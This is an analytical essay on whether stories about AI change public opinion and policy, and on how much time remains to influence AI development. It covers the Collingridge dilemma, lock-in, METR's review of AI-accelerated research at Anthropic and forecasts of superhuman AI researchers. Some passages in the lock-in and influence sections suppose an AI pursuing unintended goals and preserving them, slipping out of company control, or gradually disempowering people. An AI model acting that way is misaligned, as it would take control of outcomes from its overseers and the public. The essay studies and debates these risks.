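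A further 97 participants read a "doomsday" packet, which included a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Afterwards they thought AI's effect on society was worse and had less confidence in safety testing. Their answers on safety testing were about 37 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they had not. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views about people losing control of AI had changed, and their views about AI replacing human work hardly moved. These results compare one group before and after reading, with no comparison group that read something else, so some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

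Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They compared participants who read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity with a control group. In the two experiments that used a five-point scale, these headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent support for critics' long-standing complaint that such stories distract the public from present harms such as bias and misinformation. In one experiment, readers of the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms somewhat lower, but the effect did not reappear in the next, larger experiment.

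### From belief to policy

Changing what people believe about AI seems much easier than changing what they want done about it. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans no message, a positive message about how AI saves energy, or a negative one about how much energy it uses. On a scale from −100 to 100, people who got no message rated AI's effect on the environment at about 9. The positive message raised the rating by 21 points, and the negative message lowered it by 29.

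On a scale of the same length, the negative message increased support for environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5 points. According to the study's summary, the positive message reduced support for regulation, but the 4-point drop was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The positive message increased support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points, probably because it was about saving energy in buildings. The messages had almost the same effect whether they came from a scientist or a journalist.

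*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with a much more personal method. Participants wrote a story about their own lives under a future policy or disaster, while an AI system suggested details that fitted their circumstances. In one experiment, with 1,007 participants, the story was about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 participants, it was about a cyberattack on satellites.

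In both experiments, participants who wrote their own story felt the risk was closer than those who read a professionally written one. The effect was nearly the same size in each, enough to move an average participant from the middle of the comparison group to about the 64th percentile. For satellites, support for protective policies rose more, to about the 70th percentile. For science funding, support rose only to about the 56th percentile and did not differ significantly from support among people who had used the system to write about something unrelated. Neither topic was the future of AI, so the experiments are evidence about vivid stories in general.

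Personal detail does not always help, either. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports an experiment on climate change with American parents. A letter written as if by the parent's own future child increased emotional engagement but had no meaningful advantage over one from an unnamed person in the future. The researchers also tentatively suggest that describing a good and a bad future in the same letter made the good one seem less achievable. If they are right, telling people that AI could go either way may not motivate them.

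### From policy to action

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read one of three statements about automation and AI by a fictitious politician. The optimistic statement promised new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs, and the balanced one called the future uncertain and mentioned both possibilities. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition.

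| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Balanced | 4 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No significant change |

The paper's subtitle says that politicizing AI reduces the potential for mobilization, but the pessimistic statement had no such effect. Most surprisingly, people who read the balanced statement were more likely to want the government to act but less likely to say they would sign anything themselves. Telling people that the future is uncertain does not seem to rouse them, though that is different from telling them that the future depends on them.

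Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign a petition, and about 3% did. Part of the gap may be because the survey put the link to the petition site at the very end. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so they could measure the statements' effect on intentions but not on signing.

When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences in policy preferences between the groups. Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had collapsed in the meantime, which may have outweighed the effect of a short text about automation. People usually hear the same claims about AI again and again, so an experiment with a single reading probably underestimates the effect of a widespread story. It may also overestimate the effect of any one speech, since people outside a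 survey rarely have to answer questions about what they have just read.

Campaigners have tried to find out which messages would make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, four at a time, and asked them to choose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about human extinction did worst. The ranking doesn't show whether any message led people to act, and someone can believe a message without seeing any public action to take. In the same project's focus groups, for example, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

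### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested the effect of describing AI's future as inevitable. Participants read that AI was dangerous, useful, humanlike or bad for the climate, but none of the studies compared "this will happen whatever anyone does" with "this will happen unless people prevent it". No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of that difference, although much criticism of the AI industry depends on it.

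FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is one of two studies that come close to testing whether stories about AI change what happens. Its survey experiments asked 7,867 US adults whether it was realistic to think that "we, as a society" could reduce bias in AI. Talk of inevitability would presumably weaken that belief. Some of the messages tested stressed collective responsibility, and others described a better future that people could create together. But the surveys ran from July 2022 to March 2023 and were about bias, not about whether anyone can slow AI down.

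In the experiments reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), some participants treated an AI system's prediction of their choice as authoritative and reasoned from it when deciding what to do, although they knew nothing about how well the system could predict. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy on the scale of one person. It makes it more believable that stories about AI change what happens, but a prediction about someone's next choice is very different from a prediction about the world economy.

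A proper test would give everyone the same facts about AI but vary one sentence about whether its arrival is inevitable. One group would read that AI able to do most office work will arrive whatever governments decide. Another would read that it will probably arrive if companies continue as they are, but that governments could delay it. A third would read neither statement. Within each group, half would read that the consequences will be good and half that they will be bad, so that researchers could separate the effect of calling AI inevitable from the effect of calling it harmful.

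The researchers would ask whether people expect such AI and whether they think society could change its course. They would then offer a real petition, record who signed it and repeat the questions months later. If talk of inevitability discourages people, fewer people in the first group should sign, and the drop should be largest among those who lost faith in society's ability to act. Because so few people sign petitions, the study would need about 3,800 people in each group, or 11,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share who sign from 3% to 2%. That is nearly as many people as Battiston and colleagues surveyed.

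Researchers could use Schiff and Schiff's method to extend the test to state legislators, by putting the changed sentence in a briefing and counting the bills each legislator later sponsored. The results would be harder to interpret, because legislators talk to one another and those who read one version would soon hear about the other.

No experiment can test the last step, from action to outcome, because researchers can't rerun history with a different story. Historians can compare the chip industry's roadmaps with what firms spent and when they delivered. For AI, they would need board minutes and government papers written before a decision, to see whether anyone changed a plan because they thought the technology was unstoppable. Oldenburg and Papyshev suggest interviewing policymakers, which would help, although people who explain a decision years later have a good reason to remember it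 as inevitable.

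## Is the time for influence running out?

People who want to influence a company's decisions about AI can't wait years for the documents that explain those decisions, and if they act early they have little evidence to go on. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and others named it the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't know enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and firms depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

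Collingridge recalled that a British royal commission in the early years of motoring thought the worst problem with cars was the dust from untarred roads. The European Union had a similar difficulty with its AI Act. The European Commission's April 2021 draft had rules for particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but none for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and legislators had to add such rules while the companies that made the models lobbied over the wording.

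Collingridge advised governments to prefer options whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem.

### Path dependence and lock-in

Path dependence means that earlier choices narrow later ones. It can end in lock-in, when reversing an earlier choice has become too difficult or impossible. Even without the vested interests behind technological momentum, lock-in can persist when nearly everyone would gain from a change, because nobody gains by changing alone. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that lock-in often has less to do with technical superiority than with sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate.

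Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a classic case. George Stephenson built early British railways with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, a width he took from wagonways at coal mines. Isambard Kingdom Brunel chose just over 7 feet for the Great Western Railway, and his engines did better in official trials in 1845. But Stephenson's gauge already had about seven times as much track, and in 1846 Parliament made it the standard for new lines in Britain. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and Jedlička credits the Union's victory with speeding up the adoption of Stephenson's.

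The case also shows that people can sometimes escape lock-in. In 1886 railway companies in the American South, which had mostly used a wider gauge, agreed to switch together. Their workers moved one rail inwards on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days. No company could have done this profitably on its own, because its trains would no longer have fitted its neighbours' tracks.

### The hardware lottery

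Chips have had a similar influence on AI research. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if other ideas are just as good.

Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had worked out many of the essential methods by the end of the 1980s. But a neural network needs an enormous number of simple multiplications, and ordinary processors did most of them one after another. Graphics chips, developed for video games, could do thousands at once. Hooker notes that in 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores for a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team managed the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

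Chipmakers now design their products for neural networks. A researcher whose idea needs a different kind of calculation may therefore get slow, disappointing results and struggle to raise money for a larger test. This makes it harder to develop other kinds of AI, such as ones whose reasoning is easier to inspect.

Hooker's history shows that neural networks could not succeed until suitable chips existed, but not which of the neglected ideas would have worked. AI may also weaken this form of lock-in by writing the specialised code that makes an unusual design run well on existing chips, though some ideas would still need new chips.

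### The case that little time is left

The Collingridge dilemma gets worse when a technology changes faster than people can learn about it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, a non-profit, reviewed the company's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that the company had not simply increased its computing power for training more quickly than before. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no sign of a serious bottleneck ahead. People still directed the research, using AI mainly as an assistant.

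At that pace, legislation would fall further behind. The EU's AI Act took about 40 months from first draft to entry into force. In that time, a company progressing at 1.9 times the old rate would make as much progress as it used to make in 76 months.

Individual employees reported much larger gains. Those using the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Both figures could be right, since researchers who write code faster may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. But people are also poor judges of their own productivity. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* an eightfold rise in the code each engineer contributed per day, but added that this almost certainly overstated the true gain.

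Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits the majority of what the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic removed this material, saying it could help other developers go faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

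Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. METR had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which implies that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Even the project's most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

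If progress continues at its recent rate, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028, and adjusting the project's main model to match METR's estimate gives February 2027. These methods draw heavily on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The project's dates have also moved in both directions. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, its original scenario of April 2025 had superintelligence arriving in 2027, but by the end of 2025 its model pointed to 2034. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes in August. Forecasters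 should revise their dates when the evidence changes, but a date that has moved by several years within twelve months could move again.

In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. But if companies do nothing to slow down, he would be surprised if they had nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

### Institutions that might never end

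Haste would matter less if people could correct their mistakes later. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove the usual reasons institutions change or collapse. Rulers die, and their successors often want something else. Officials drift from the founders' purposes, and subjects rebel. An institution run by AI could store exact copies of its goals in many places, check the AI systems in charge against those copies, and restore any system that had changed. If it also had enough economic and military power to defeat every rival, it might pursue the same goals for millions of years.

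The argument shows at most that such an institution is possible. Building one would require AI that reliably pursued the goals the founders gave it, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. But an AI that pursued some other goal could use the same methods to preserve it, so a failure to control AI would not remove the danger of lock-in.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Sped up tenfold, the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted about 31 hours. They accept that people could leave many problems to wiser AI systems later, but argue that people need to decide some questions, such as who will control those systems, before the systems exist.

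According to Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the first division of star systems would strongly influence who ended up owning them, even if the owners later traded some. The essay gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will begin within ten years. The AI Futures Project's forecast is much more confident.

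### Reasons to expect more time

Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of slow adoption suggests that even if a company automated its research in 2027, hospitals, courts and employers would still have years to decide whether and how to use the results. Each could refuse a system, test it first or keep staff who could take over if it failed. This is a good reason to expect people to keep their influence over many uses of AI. It is less reassuring about what a company might do with a powerful unreleased model, or what the model might do if the company lost control of it.

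*The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D, 2024) suggests that people could even gain influence over the course of history. It notes that people are good at planning buildings and vaccination campaigns, but seldom manage to decide what international politics will look like in fifty years. They understand long-run effects poorly, tend to care more about the near future and find it hard to cooperate. AI could improve both foresight and cooperation. For example, two governments could give confidential information to AI negotiators, then delete the negotiators once they reached an agreement, so that neither government learned the other's secrets. AI inspectors could similarly check whether a rival was keeping a promise to slow down.

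The governments would first have to trust those systems, and they may not have trustworthy ones in time. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D think a broad cooperative coalition is probably not feasible today but might become so before the critical moment. Their argument also supports urgency, because anyone who could steer history well enough could prevent later forces from displacing them, and their control would probably be permanent. *The Choice Transition* lists a democratic world republic and an immortal dictator among those who might end up in control. A dictator might gain control sooner because they would need to persuade fewer people.

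Jedlička questions the idea that people could lose control gradually without much resistance. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario they call gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer serve human interests. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) describes smaller harms, such as manipulation and economic disruption, that build up until society collapses. Jedlička objects that both scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but neglect feedback that would limit it, such as organised resistance. As examples of resistance, he cites the Hollywood screenwriters' strike and the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812.

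Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of superintelligence change society enough to redirect AI. It could come before superintelligence exists and might even prevent it. He says its timing would be hard to predict, like that of revolutions, which often surprise even those who take part. Years of apparent passivity would therefore be weak evidence that people would never resist.

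But resistance can fail. Jedlička accepts that the Luddites had little lasting direct effect, and that suppressing a revolt may entrench the existing order. His historical cases also come from societies whose rulers needed workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-assisted security forces to make rebellion much harder. If they are right, people have the most power to resist while employers and governments still depend on them, which may be before the harm is obvious.

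### Where people have recently had influence

People have had some of their clearest results when trying to influence local building projects. Early in 2026, hundreds of residents of Festus, Missouri, a city of about 14,000, filled a high school gymnasium to ask how a $6 billion data centre would affect their electricity bills, water and land values. The council approved the project. Senator Hawley, a Missouri Republican, recounts in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026) that a few weeks later voters removed every incumbent council member up for re-election. The election gave councillors elsewhere a reason to take such questions more seriously, though it did not in itself cancel the approval.

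In Chile, opponents including the water campaign group Mosacat changed Google's plans for a data centre in Cerrillos, near Santiago. In February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the project's permit and required a new assessment of the effects of climate change. That September, Google said it would restart the application with an air-cooled design.

Local opponents can affect where companies build data centers and on what terms, but a company that meets resistance in one town can often build in another. Opponents would slow AI development only if so many places refused that companies ran short of sites or electricity.

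State legislators have begun to regulate AI companies. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) notes that California rejected AI regulation in 2024 but had passed some by December 2025, when New York was about to follow. California's law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law gives officials more information about dangerous models but does not require companies to get permission before training them.

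Candidates of both parties also campaigned on AI in the congressional elections of November 2026, raising job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Democrats won both houses and will take control in January 2027. The newsletter Transformer wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, which may influence legislators more than the overall result does.

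Congress has not yet turned this into a ban. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover existing systems. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Any such law would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

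Outsiders have had less visible effect on the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic have paused or delayed some training, but their executives decided when to stop and resume. China's binding rules on AI-generated content are a clearer example of a law that affects models directly. Jedlička cites tests in which some Chinese models refused politically sensitive questions, as one would expect under those rules. Developers may pass such behaviour on to later models. These refusals are evidence that governments can shape what models do, but they also show that a government can use this power against its own citizens.

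### Signs that influence is closing

A few companies and governments control much of what frontier AI requires. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, although Transformer reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype. Outsiders can use this concentration to regulate AI only while it lasts.

| What AI depends on | Who can still influence it | A sign that influence is closing |
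|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Manufacturers and the governments that license exports | Developers can train leading models on a few ordinary chips |
| Data centres | Councils, courts and electricity regulators | National governments routinely overrule local refusals |
| Research at frontier companies | Executives, employees, investors and regulators | AI can continue the research without the employees who object |
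| Use in workplaces and public services | Managers, unions and legislators | Nobody remains who could do the work if the AI were switched off |

Another warning sign would be a longer delay before outsiders learn what companies have built. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published this judgement on 5 November, almost four months later. The public might not have heard it without METR's access, so the review is also evidence that outsiders can still gain influence.

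Mowshowitz defines the "point of no return" as the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. He thinks humanity could pass it in 2027 but probably won't. He also thinks people are more likely to lose control gradually than at one identifiable moment. He therefore rejects plans that would take until after 2027 to work, as well as plans that would fail if the crucial events came later.

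A calculation with invented numbers shows why it can make sense to act before knowing the deadline. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that it will need a certain safeguard, and that it will know in two years. Adopting the safeguard now does 1 unit of harm if it turns out to be unnecessary. Waiting does 20 units of harm if the safeguard turns out to be necessary but it is too late to adopt it. If *q* is the chance that two years will be too late, the expected harm is 10*q* from waiting (½ × *q* × 20) and ½ from acting now. The government should act now if *q* is more than 5%.

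The answer depends heavily on how much harm an unnecessary safeguard would do. If the harm is 10 instead of 1, perhaps because the safeguard delays useful medicines or is very hard to repeal, acting now makes sense only when *q* is above 50%. To limit that harm, a legislature could follow Collingridge's advice and require companies to report their largest training runs under a rule that expires after three years unless legislators vote to renew it.
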